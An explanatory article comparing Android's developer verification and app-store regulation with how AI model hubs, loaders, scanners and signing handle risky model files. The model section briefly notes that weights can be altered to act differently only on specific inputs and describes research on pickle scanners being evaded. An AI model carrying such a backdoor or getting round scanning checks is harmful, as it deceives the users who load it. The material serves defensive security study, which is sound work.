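### What the phone checks

A new system service, Android Developer Verifier, checks whether a verified developer has registered an app. Google began installing it automatically on most devices in June 2026. 9to5Google reports that Google uses Play services, its own background software, to bring the check to older versions of Android. The check covers certified devices with Android 7 or later. The service puzzled some users when it appeared, and Batista (2026) assured Brazilian readers in *‘Android Developer Verifier’ apareceu no celular?* that it was an official Google program.

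The new check partly closes a gap in Android's older one, which protects updates but not first installations. Suppose a criminal makes a fake banking app with the real app's package name and signs it with a new key. The verifier should reject the fake even on a phone that has never had the real app, because the bank has registered that name with a different key.

But the criminal could choose a different package name and register it under a stolen or borrowed identity. The fake app would then pass the registration check, although Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, might still detect it. A thief who had copied the bank's own signing key could get a fake app past the check without registering anything.

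Google mainly argues that registration makes it harder for blocked criminals to return. In *Android developer verification*, a post about early access to the program, it describes the current situation as "an endless game of whack-a-mole" and says that requiring real identities makes attacks more expensive to repeat. That is plausible, but criminals have already bought verified accounts and certificates to get Windows drivers signed, so a similar trade in Android accounts seems likely. How much registration helps will depend on what those accounts cost and how quickly Google closes them.

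### Installing an app without full registration

Google offers several ways to install apps from developers who have not fully verified their identity:

| Route | What the developer gives Google | Who can install the app |
|---|---|---|
| Full account, for comparison | Identity documents and $25 | Anyone, as before |
| Limited distribution account | Legal name and address, but no government ID or fee | Users of up to 50 devices, by invitation |
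| Android Debug Bridge (ADB) | Nothing | Anyone who can connect the device to a computer |
| Advanced flow | Nothing | Anyone who has completed a one-time setup |

Limited distribution accounts are for students and hobbyists. The developer sends a link or QR code, the recipient agrees on the phone, and the developer registers that phone in the console. Google originally set the limit at 20 devices and later raised it to 50.

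Google recommends limited distribution accounts to developers who don't want to verify their identity, but the accounts are not anonymous. In March 2026, Forsythe wrote in *Android developer verification* that developers would need only an email account to get started. Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* now also asks for a Google payments profile, which contains the developer's legal name and address, though Google doesn't ask for a document to confirm them.

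ADB is a tool developers use to install and test apps from a computer, usually over a USB cable. Apps installed this way, including ones the user has modified, are exempt from the check. This suits people who are comfortable typing commands, but it is a poor way to distribute an app to the public.

Companies can also use their own app stores to install unregistered apps on phones they manage. Google cannot legally verify developers in countries under comprehensive sanctions, so it does not run the check on phones there. If developers in those countries have users elsewhere, those users' phones will still treat the apps as unregistered.

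### The advanced flow and its 24-hour wait

Google designed the advanced flow to counter a type of scam common in Southeast Asia. A caller tells the victim that someone has broken into their bank account and that they must install a "verification app" to protect their money. The caller stays on the line and coaches the victim past the phone's warnings. The app then reads the victim's notifications, including the bank's login codes, and the scammer empties the account.

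Google began releasing the flow in August 2026. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains the reasons for each stage, and Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) gives the exact settings:

1. The user turns on Developer Options, a normally hidden menu, and opens "Apps from unverified developers". Google wanted to avoid a bypass that a victim could activate with one tap.
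2. The user switches on "Allow apps from unverified developers" and unlocks the setting with the phone's usual screen lock.
3. The user confirms that nobody is pressuring them to make the change.
4. The user restarts the phone, which ends any phone call or remote-access session that a scammer is using.
5. The user waits 24 hours, so that the victim has time to think or ask someone for advice.
6. The user returns to the setting, authenticates again and allows unregistered apps for either seven days or indefinitely.

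The phone still displays a warning before installing each unregistered app, but the user can choose "Install anyway". The user can turn Developer Options off again after the setup, which matters because some banking apps won't run while the menu is on. A user who turns the flow off by mistake has 10 minutes to turn it back on without waiting again. According to Android Authority's *Google just gave Android power users a huge sideloading win* (2026), the setting can also carry over to a new phone.

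The wait is probably the most useful step, because a coached victim who is asked about pressure will answer that there is none. A scammer can call again the next day, but by then the victim may have spoken to the bank or a relative. The flow gives much less protection to someone who chose "indefinitely" a year earlier, because only the final warning remains when a scammer calls.

The requirement also applies to updates. Once it covers the source of an unregistered app, even a user who installed the app years ago will need the advanced flow or ADB to update it. Mishaal Rahman, who handles Google's relations with the Android community, defended this by pointing out that an app installed before the rule took effect could later receive a malicious update. But people who use harmless unregistered apps and never set up either method can miss security fixes.

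### What the September stage covers

Google originally planned to apply the rule in September 2026 to every app installed on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's older help page, *Understanding Android developer verification*, still describes that plan, as do some later reports and guides.

In June 2026, Google (2026) limited the first stage to installs from seven stores:

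- Google Play
- Samsung's Galaxy Store
- HONOR App Market
- OPPO App Market
- Transsion's Palm Store
- vivo's V-Appstore
- Xiaomi's GetApps

The same announcement added that users could sideload unregistered apps through ADB or the advanced flow from 30 September, which seemed to imply that ordinary sideloading would also change that day. Google clarified in an answer updated in July that the requirements do not yet apply to apps that users sideload directly or get from other stores. Someone in São Paulo can therefore still install an unregistered app downloaded from its developer's website.

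The next stage will close that route. In November 2026, Google's *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027* announced the worldwide rollout. Google plans to start with the same seven distributors, then extend the check to all countries and "all installation sources" over several months (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

Google says the September launch was successful, but it does not appear to have published how many installs the check has blocked or whether fraud has fallen in the four countries. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the start of enforcement without any such figures. Large effects would be surprising at this stage, because Google had already registered over 99% of Play developers' apps by June and the banking scam Google describes relies on apps from outside the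 stores. A better test will come when the rule reaches sideloaded apps, if banks or governments publish comparable fraud figures from before and after.

### What Google's figures measure

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Because this figure measures installs, one app with a billion users counts as much as a million apps with a thousand users each, and the rest could include many small apps. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) observes that the unregistered share is small "unless the app is yours". The figure also combines installs from Google Play with those from other sources. For installs from outside Play, which the rule will affect most, Google said in June only that registered apps made up "a large majority".

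Google's figures for malware are harder to interpret. Frey wrote in August 2025 that a recent analysis had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. In March 2026, Forsythe wrote that there was over 90 times more from "sideloaded sources". Neither post explains how Google measured this, what it counted as malware or what period the analysis covered.

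The comparison could be between rates. If one in every 100,000 Play installs were malicious, a ratio of 90 would mean 90 in every 100,000 sideloaded installs, or fewer than one in a thousand. The comparison could also be between total numbers of malicious apps or installs, in which case the ratio would depend on how much people sideload. The increase from 50 to 90 may reflect more malware, better detection or the slightly different wording.

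How much malware is prevented by registration will depend on how many malicious apps come from people who can't or won't supply an identity. Even a precise ratio would not show this. Google has required verification on Play since 2023 and says it has seen how well this works, but its announcements of the new rule give no figures from before and after the Play requirement.

Forsythe also cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. Those numbers cover all kinds of scams, many of which don't involve installing an app.

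### F-Droid's objection

F-Droid, the catalog of open-source apps, was an early critic. According to Winaero, F-Droid builds most of its apps from source code and signs them itself. Its copy of an app can therefore have the same package name as the developer's copy but a different key.

F-Droid said that it could not force independent developers to register with Google, and that it could not register the apps itself because this would in effect take exclusive distribution rights away from their developers. It predicted that the rule would "end the F-Droid project". According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project also questioned the need for the rule, since malware had repeatedly appeared in Google's own store and Play Protect could already detect and remove malicious apps.

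Google has since made registration easier. A developer can register several keys for one package name and can authorize an app store to handle the process. Google has also published a guide for apps in open-source catalogs. But a developer still has to open an account and, for wide distribution, prove their identity. A volunteer who no longer maintains a useful app they wrote may never register.

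F-Droid is still operating. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reported in September that F-Droid was about to release a completely rewritten version of its store app. This does not disprove F-Droid's prediction, because the check did not yet apply to its downloads.

### Anonymity and cost

Some developers have good reasons to hide their names, such as those who write privacy tools or apps that a government dislikes. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) warns that the rule endangers developers' safety. EFF asks why Google needs to see a driver's license to judge whether an app is safe. That objection partly misses Google's stated purpose, because Google claims that a known developer is easier to stop, not that the license shows an app is safe.

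EFF's concern about government pressure is more serious. EFF notes that Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, at least partly in response to US government threats, and says that Google quickly took similar action. Registration would give Google a record of who wrote such an app even if the developer had never used Google Play.

Google replies that it must balance developers' privacy with users' safety and that it uses the information only to verify identities and register apps. It also says its process for handling government requests will not change. Under that process, Google may have to hand over information, so this does little to reassure a developer who fears their own government. Such a developer can stay anonymous to Google only by relying on users to install the app through ADB or the advanced flow.

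Google says the $25 fee helps cover administrative costs and investment in protecting Android, and that it resembles the fee for joining Google Play. It also says registering an app takes less than ten minutes. The fee and the time are trivial for a company but a larger burden for a volunteer who gives an app away, especially one who has trouble making an international payment. Google has said it is working on more ways to pay.

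### Who controls the exceptions

Keep Android Open, a campaign that a member of F-Droid's board launched in October 2025, argues that Google should have no say over apps distributed outside its store. The campaign published an open letter in February 2026, and more than 60 organizations had signed it by late April. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists EFF, the Tor Project and Proton among the signatories and says they want Google to withdraw the requirement. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* quotes the letter's complaint that Google is extending its authority into channels "where it has no legitimate operational role". The campaign also encourages supporters to complain to competition regulators.

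Google answers that developers remain free to use any store or website and that most users will notice no difference. It has also made concessions. Under the plan it first announced, ordinary users could install apps from unregistered developers only through ADB. Google added the advanced flow after complaints from experienced users, allowed the setting to carry over to new phones and postponed the check on sideloaded apps. Many enthusiasts remained unhappy. After Google published the details in March, 79% of more than 7,300 respondents to an Android Authority poll said the rules made Android less open or were overkill.

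A user who completes the advanced flow's setup can install apps from unregistered developers, so Keep Android Open overstates the current rule when it says that Google will still block all such apps. But the campaign, which says the flow "is not a solution", also points out that Google delivers it through Play services and so could restrict or remove it without updating Android or asking users.

Google also says that registration helps it enforce its safety policies. Until now, a developer banned from Play could still offer the app on a website or in another store. Once the check covers every source, withdrawing a developer's registration would block ordinary installs and updates from all of them. An honest developer who fails an identity check could also lose access, as some Windows driver developers did in spring 2026.

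## When competition law limits the power to refuse apps

A platform owner that can refuse a harmful app can also refuse a competitor's app, or one whose developer won't pay. In August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to its game Fortnite so players could buy items without Apple or Google taking a 30% commission. Both companies removed the game from their stores. Android players could still download it from Epic's website, but iPhone players could not, because iOS would not run a copy Apple had not authorized.

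The signature check that keeps malware off iPhones therefore also protected Apple's commission. The problem is worse with a rival app store, because Apple would be inspecting a direct competitor's product and could delay it, charge for it or reject it. Lawmakers and courts have since tried to limit the commercial use of this power while keeping the protection against malware.

### The EU's rule and its two security exceptions

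The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. In September 2023 the Commission designated Apple for iOS and the App Store, and Google for Android and Google Play. Apple challenged its designation, but iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports that an EU court upheld it for both iOS and the App Store in July 2026.

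Article 6(4) of the Act requires a designated gatekeeper to let people install and use outside apps and app stores, and get them without going through the gatekeeper's own services. The gatekeeper must also let outside stores ask users to make them the default.

The article has two exceptions for security. The first, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, lets the gatekeeper take measures to stop outside apps from endangering "the integrity of the hardware or operating system", if those measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. The second covers measures and settings that help users protect their own security, but these can't be the default settings. The gatekeeper has to justify its measures in both cases.

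The two exceptions could lead to different results for malware and fraud. An app that exploits a bug to take over the phone endangers the operating system, but a fake cryptocurrency wallet that asks for the user's recovery phrase can take the user's money while iOS works as designed. On a narrow reading, Apple could block the first app for everyone but could offer protection against the second only as a setting that users turn on. In practice, Apple checks for both before it lets any outside app run.

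### What Apple checks before an outside app can run

Since March 2024, people in the EU have been able to install iPhone apps from outside stores, which Apple calls alternative app marketplaces. They can also install apps from the websites of developers Apple has approved. Apple must notarize each app first. This process is much stricter than Mac notarization, and users can't override a refusal.

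Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* groups the requirements under five headings:

- Accuracy: the app must correctly represent its developer, what it does and what it costs.
- Functionality: it must be free of serious bugs and work with the current version of iOS.
- Safety: it must not promote physical harm.
- Security: it must not spread malware, download executable code, read data outside its own storage area or tell users to weaken their phone's security.
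- Privacy: it must not collect or send private data without the user's knowledge.

Software scans the app for malware, and a human reviewer checks that it works as advertised, according to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024). Apple then encrypts and signs the app. During installation, the phone checks that nobody has altered the app and that it came through an authorized store or website. If Apple later finds known malware in the app, it can block new installations and stop existing copies from opening.

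Apps in the App Store go through all these checks and must also follow Apple's rules on content and commerce. In February 2025, an outside store called AltStore PAL released Hot Tub, a pornography app, which Apple's own store would have banned. AltStore advertised it as approved by Apple. Apple correctly objected that notarizing an app did not mean endorsing it, but it had still signed an app it strongly disliked. In that case, at least, Apple kept its security check separate from its content rules.

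### Apps that Apple refused to notarize

Other decisions were harder to defend as security measures. In June 2024, Apple refused to notarize UTM SE, an app that lets an iPhone run operating systems made for other computers. The app's developers said Apple cited its ban on downloading executable code and told them that an exception for some emulators applied only in the App Store. If that account is right, Apple applied a stricter rule to apps in rival stores than to apps in its own. Apple approved UTM SE the next month.

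In July 2024, Epic publicly complained that Apple had twice rejected its new store because an "Install" button and a label about in-app purchases looked too much like Apple's. Apple approved the store that same day but asked Epic to change the design later. A misleading button could conceivably confuse users, but it would not endanger the phone.

Tsai's *Posts Tagged “App Marketplaces”*, an index of his blog, records two more refusals: Mini vMac, an emulator of early Macs, in November 2024, and Clip, a clipboard manager, in June 2025. In summer 2025, Apple also withdrew iTorrent, a file-sharing app, from outside stores, citing government sanctions. These are only the cases that developers publicized. Without figures for how many apps Apple refuses and why, outsiders can't tell whether such disputes are common.

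### What it costs to leave the App Store

Apple also charges for apps that it doesn't distribute. Its first EU terms included a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year. App developers paid only for installations above one million, but Apple's *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union* says that the operator of a rival store paid from the first installation. The developer of a free game that three million people installed would owe €1 million a year, however little the game earned from optional purchases. Apple later exempted developers with no revenue.

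Apple (2026) announced in August that it would replace this fee with a 5% commission on digital sales from 1 October. If the same game had €2 million in sales, its developer would now owe €100,000. The new rates for EU sales are:

| How the customer pays | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store app, through Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store app, through another payment system | 20% | 10% |
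| App Store app, through a link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| App from another store or a website | 5% | None |

The reduced rates cover small developers, members of certain Apple programs, and subscriptions after the first year.

Apple justifies the 5% commission as payment for the tools and technology it gives developers, not as the cost of security checks. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the outside store Aptoide, welcomed the change and said it could help developers with different business models compete more fairly. Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy told Xinhua that the commission still gave Apple a major advantage over its competitors (*Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026). Developers must also report their outside sales to Apple, including transactions that customers never completed, so Apple learns a good deal about its rivals'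 business.

### The closing of Epic's developer account

Epic planned to open its own store on European iPhones through a Swedish subsidiary, and Apple approved the subsidiary's developer account in February 2024. Phil Schiller, who ran Apple's App Store, then asked Tim Sweeney, Epic's head, for assurance that Epic would keep to its agreements this time, and Sweeney gave it. Apple closed the account in early March anyway. Its lawyers called Epic untrustworthy and cited Sweeney's public criticism of Apple's plans for complying with the Act. Apple also said that a US court had given it the right to close any Epic account at its discretion.

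Epic announced the closure on 6 March, one day before Apple had to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Apple for an explanation. On 8 March Apple restored the account, saying Epic had promised to follow its rules.

Apple had a real grievance, because Epic had deliberately broken its contract in 2020. But nobody had accused the Swedish company of distributing anything harmful, and without the account it could not have offered a store. Apple used its control over signing to settle a contract dispute, as it had with Facebook's enterprise certificate in 2019, but this time a regulator could object within a day.

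### The security defense in American courts

In *Epic v. Apple*, Epic argued that Apple could keep iPhones safe without controlling every sale, for example by notarizing apps from outside its store, as it does on the Mac. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified in 2021 that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave his testimony little weight because Apple had always told customers that the Mac was secure, and Federighi had no data comparing malware among notarized Mac apps with malware on iPhones.

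She still accepted that central distribution and human review improved security, especially against apps that trick the user. She found that Epic had not shown that its alternatives would work as well at a similar cost. An appeals court agreed in 2023, noting that Epic had not made clear how Apple would be paid under those alternatives. Apple's current EU scheme, which combines human review with a 5% commission, is one possible way to pay Apple.

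American courts have therefore not ordered Apple to allow outside stores. Epic won only its challenge to Apple's ban on developers telling customers about other ways to pay, and Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to lift that ban. From January 2024 Apple let developers link to their own websites, but it charged up to 27% on the resulting purchases and showed a full-screen warning before the customer left the app. Internal documents showed that Apple employees had chosen words for the warning because they sounded frightening. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, barred any commission on those purchases and limited the warning to a neutral message.

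Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple may charge for costs truly necessary to support the links, once the judge has approved a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for most apps and 5% for small businesses' apps. Epic says Apple's own figures support a rate of zero. Apple can't charge a fee until the judge decides.

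On 11 January 2027, the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over whether a judge can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order when its text did not mention the conduct. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the US Solicitor General's brief took a view similar to Apple's on this point. IANS's *32 US states back Epic in Supreme Court fight* (2026) reports that 32 states and the District of Columbia want the court to uphold the contempt finding. The outcome will affect fees but won't decide who may install apps on an iPhone.

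Google did worse, although its system was more open. In *Epic v. Google*, it defended its restrictions, including its warnings about sideloading, partly as protection for users. In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in Android app distribution and in-app payments. The jury didn't give reasons, so it's unclear what it made of the security argument. Much of the other evidence concerned deals that gave phone makers and developers incentives not to support rivals to Google's store.

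Judge James Donato's order of October 2024 required Google to distribute rival stores through Google Play and give them access to its catalog of apps. The order let Google check those stores and their apps for safety, but only with measures comparable to those it used for its own store. Google could charge a reasonable fee based on its actual costs. If a rival challenged a requirement, Google would have to prove that the requirement was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored.

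Google lost its appeal in July 2025. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026), an EFF article, reported in October 2026 that rival stores had begun to appear in Google Play. The remedy that allows this applies in the United States. Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026) reports that Google has created a voluntary program to certify outside stores in other countries. The program was due to start on 1 December.

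### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's smartphone software law took full effect on 18 December 2025. It forbids Apple and Google from keeping other app stores off their phones. The law makes an exception for measures needed for cybersecurity, privacy, the protection of young people and certain other purposes, but only if the company has no less restrictive way to achieve the same aim. Fraud and harm to children fit this wording much more easily than the EU's phrase about the integrity of the operating system.

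Apple responded by allowing outside stores in Japan, but it notarizes their apps, authorizes each store and charges a 5% commission. It does not let users in Japan install apps directly from developers' websites, an option it offers only in the EU.

The UK has been more cautious. In October 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", which allows it to impose rules on their mobile platforms. It announced its first step on app stores in February 2026, obtaining commitments from both companies instead of making rules. They agreed to review and rank apps fairly and objectively, and not to misuse information that developers give them during review. The commitments don't require Apple to allow outside app stores.

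Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has gone further in criticizing Apple. In October 2025, it ruled in a class action for iPhone and iPad users that Apple had abused its dominant position and charged unfair prices. Apple had argued that its restrictions were part of an integrated system that kept users safe, but the tribunal found them neither necessary nor proportionate for that purpose. Apple said it would appeal. The tribunal's finding was nearly the opposite of what American judges had concluded about the same phones.

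### How much safer the official stores are

Apple argues that a single point of inspection protects even users who would never choose another store, because a school, an employer or a popular app might require them to use one. It is particularly worried about apps distributed from developers' own websites, where there is no store operator to remove a bad app and, Apple says, a criminal could operate for a long time before anyone noticed. The Brussels think tank ECIPE, in *Cybersecurity at Risk*, wants the EU to exempt security restrictions from penalties when they address imminent threats supported by evidence.

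Many developers accept the need for malware checks but object that Apple performs them and sets the terms. In *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026), one commenter argues that the Digital Markets Act should let a developer reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. Another asks why people can run whatever they like on a Mac, after some warnings, but not on a phone. Tsai likes the simpler terms but thinks the EU was "tricked or surrendered".

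The published evidence doesn't settle the argument. In 2021, Apple cited reports by the network company Nokia that Android devices had 15 to 47 times as many malware infections as iPhones. Those figures compare whole platforms, which also differ in how quickly they receive security updates, what apps can do and who uses them, so they don't isolate the effect of sideloading. Google's figures comparing sideloaded sources with Google Play come closer to isolating it, but Google hasn't explained its method.

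Official stores also distribute a lot of malware. World Commerce Review's *Entry and competition in mobile app stores* cites a Kaspersky estimate of 600 million malware downloads on Android in 2023, all from Google Play. Apple's stricter review still admitted the fake wallet apps that Kaspersky found in 2026. According to the article, no regulator is known to have evaluated the security of either company's store.

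iPhones in the EU have allowed outside app stores since 2024, while American ones have not, so comparing infections and fraud losses in the two places could help show whether outside stores make phones less safe. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and people who use outside stores may differ from those who don't. Even if a study found no added harm, it would provide little evidence about unrestricted sideloading, because Apple has inspected all the outside apps.

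### Which checks regulators have accepted

In June 2024, the Commission opened an investigation under Article 6(4) into three of Apple's conditions: the Core Technology Fee, the series of screens users had to get through to install an outside app, and the eligibility rules for developers. According to SCL's *European Commission provides update on investigations into Apple under Digital Markets Act* (2024), the Commission also continued a separate inquiry into how Apple checked and reviewed apps.

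Reporters at Xataka On tried the installation process and found it so long that it seemed designed to put people off. Xataka On's *The European Commission Opens Another Investigation into Apple* notes that a developer who wanted to distribute apps from a website needed two years of good standing with Apple and an app with over a million first installations in the EU in the previous year. These requirements would exclude most criminals, but also nearly all honest new developers.

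In April 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that all three conditions broke the Act. It did not make the same finding about notarization. On the same day, it fined Apple €500 million for a separate breach, restricting how developers told customers about offers elsewhere.

In its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), the free-expression group Article 19 told the Commission that Apple's conduct was "neither strictly necessary nor proportionate" and that it stopped people from effectively using outside apps and stores.

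The August 2026 terms dealt with most of what the Commission had questioned. Apple dropped the fee per installation and promised to update the installation screens. A developer can now qualify to run a store or distribute from a website by meeting one of seven criteria, such as an audit by a licensed accountant, venture funding or a million installations worldwide. Nonprofits can qualify too. A hobbyist who meets none of the criteria can still offer an app through someone else's store.

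Apple kept notarization for every app. The Commission welcomed the new terms and said it would monitor how Apple applied them. Lovejoy (2026) concluded in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* that the dispute appeared to be over. So the Commission has tolerated a system in which Apple inspects, signs and can disable every outside app, but it has not formally ruled that each part of the inspection is necessary. A developer whose app Apple refuses for a trivial reason could still argue that the refusal was disproportionate.

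Judge Donato also allowed the platform owner to inspect apps, but he set a clearer test by requiring the owner to apply the standard it uses for its own store and to charge no more than the inspection costs. Apple's reported treatment of UTM SE would probably not have met the first condition, and a commission on sales would not meet the second.

No competition authority appears to have ruled on Android developer verification by December 2026. Google's original announcement quoted praise from government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand and from Brazil's banking federation, but they were concerned with fraud rather than competition. In the EU, Google would have to justify the check under Article 6(4). That may be difficult under the first exception, because the check doesn't test whether an app endangers the phone. The second exception doesn't fit well either, because the check will be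 on by default. Google could cite the advanced flow as evidence that the rule is proportionate, but a regulator would also have to consider how the 24-hour wait affects rival stores.

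## What model hubs and loaders check today

No company controls how people load AI models the way Apple controls how they install iPhone apps. Users typically download a model from a hub, a site that hosts model files, and open it with a loader, a program or library that reads those files into memory. The largest public hub, Hugging Face, hosts millions of models and also publishes Transformers, a popular loader. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous contents, and some loaders refuse certain risky files by default. A standard for signing models has existed since 2025, but loaders generally leave signature checks to the user.

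### What a downloaded model contains

A language model usually arrives as a folder of files. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, take up most of the space. A configuration file gives details such as the number of layers, and the loader uses these details to build an empty model before filling in the weights. A tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model works with. Many models also have a template, which arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects.

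The loader normally supplies the code that does the calculations, so the download only needs to contain data. But some models have designs that the loader doesn't support. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (2026) describes how hubs let publishers include their own code for loading or configuring such models. That code runs on the user's computer. Loading a file of weights can also run code if the publisher saved it in the pickle format.

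### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, traditionally used it to save model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can supply data, import a Python function by name, and call that function with the data.

Legitimate model files need these instructions. To rebuild a dictionary of weights, for example, the file may import Python's function for making dictionaries and call it with the entries. But the file's author chooses the function, so a malicious file can instead import one that runs any command it is given.

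Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by taking a file that contains a short sentence and adding instructions that print a taunt. When someone opens the file, Python prints the taunt and then returns the sentence as usual. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the user would get a working model with no sign that anything else had happened.

Hugging Face's safetensors format has no instructions for importing or calling functions. Each file begins with a header that lists every array of numbers with its name, type, shape and position. If the header describes an array of two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers, the loader copies 12 bytes from the stated position. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader. Like safetensors, GGUF, another common format, restricts files to data.

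Safe formats don't make the weights trustworthy. Google warns that an attacker could alter a model so that it behaves differently only on specific inputs. The altered model would load from a safetensors file without running any hidden code.

### What loaders refuse by default

According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers uses the safetensors version of a model's weights if one is available. The user must set `trust_remote_code` to true to load a model that needs its publisher's own code. Hugging Face also recommends specifying an exact version of the model, because the publisher could otherwise change the code after the user has looked at it.

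In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained that from version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function would accept only weights by default. The function still reads pickle files, but it calls only functions on a short approved list. Users can add functions to the list or turn the restriction off with one setting.

Such restrictions block some harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of PickleBall, another restricted loader, which failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. The failures included 36 of the 51 models from the YOLO object-detection family. A user who can't load a model they want has an obvious reason to turn the protection off, and doing so is much easier than getting past Android's 24-hour wait.

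Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Hugging Face has tried to move publishers to safetensors with a tool that converts their weights and proposes the new version as a change to the repository. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that publishers had not merged 83.5% of these proposals.

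### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans every file each time a publisher changes a repository. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to look for known malware. Because ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, a separate scan lists the functions that each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones. This scan reads the file's instructions without running them.

Hugging Face also displays results from outside companies. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for attacks in pickle and in Keras, another model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. JFrog, a software security company, has a scanner that tries to work out what code inside weights does, since such code is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's page on JFrog in the same series. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on the site too.

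These scans resemble Apple's notarization, but failing one has milder consequences. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site warns users about a repository with an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove the file. The document doesn't describe blocking the download or issuing a signed ticket that a loader could check later. A user who downloads the model through a script may never see the warning on the web page.

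### How well the scanners work

Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof", and researchers have repeatedly confirmed this. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face and the scanners did not detect it.

A scanner has to find the same pickle data that the loader will run. This is difficult because PyTorch and other libraries can read pickle data from several kinds of archive and in several ways. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) counted 22 such loading paths. The best scanner it tested, Protect AI's online service, handled only three of them, all partially.

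JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Two arose because PickleScan could fail to read a file that PyTorch would still load. Android's Master Key and Janus flaws had the same basic cause. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in September. JFrog sells a competing product, but the maintainers' fixes confirm the flaws were real.

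It is also hard to decide which functions are dangerous. Many scanners use a list of forbidden functions, and attackers look for harmful ones that aren't on it. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) instead found a way to abuse functions that scanners treat as safe. This method evaded the scanners they tested 63% of the time. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which they believe no earlier attack had done.

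Stricter scanners produce more false alarms. Qin and colleagues tested three open-source scanners, mostly on harmless files for which Hugging Face had no scan result:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged, of those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Files that Hugging Face failed to scan may be unusual, so the error rates for ordinary files could be lower. But the harmless files apparently also included all 21 that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe in these popular repositories. If so, those warnings were all false alarms, and users who see enough false alarms may start ignoring real warnings too.

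Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines which functions a file imports and how it uses each one. It detected all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the test themselves, and attackers have had little time so far to look for ways around the scanner.

### How a publisher signs a model

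Even a perfect scanner would not show who made a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a Model Signing specification in June 2025 that covers both who made a model and whether its files have changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the specification works with any file format and stores the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model.

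The signing tool first hashes each file and puts the results in a list called a manifest. Suppose a model has three files, each containing only a few characters. With SHA-256, the manifest would contain these entries:

| File | Contents | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | {} | 44136fa3 |
| tokenizer.json | abc | ba7816bf |
| model.safetensors | hello | 2cf24dba |

The publisher then signs the whole manifest. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the tool packs the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them into one file, called model.sig by default.

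The publisher can sign in four ways, which differ in what the user has to trust:

| Signing method | What the user relies on |
|---|---|
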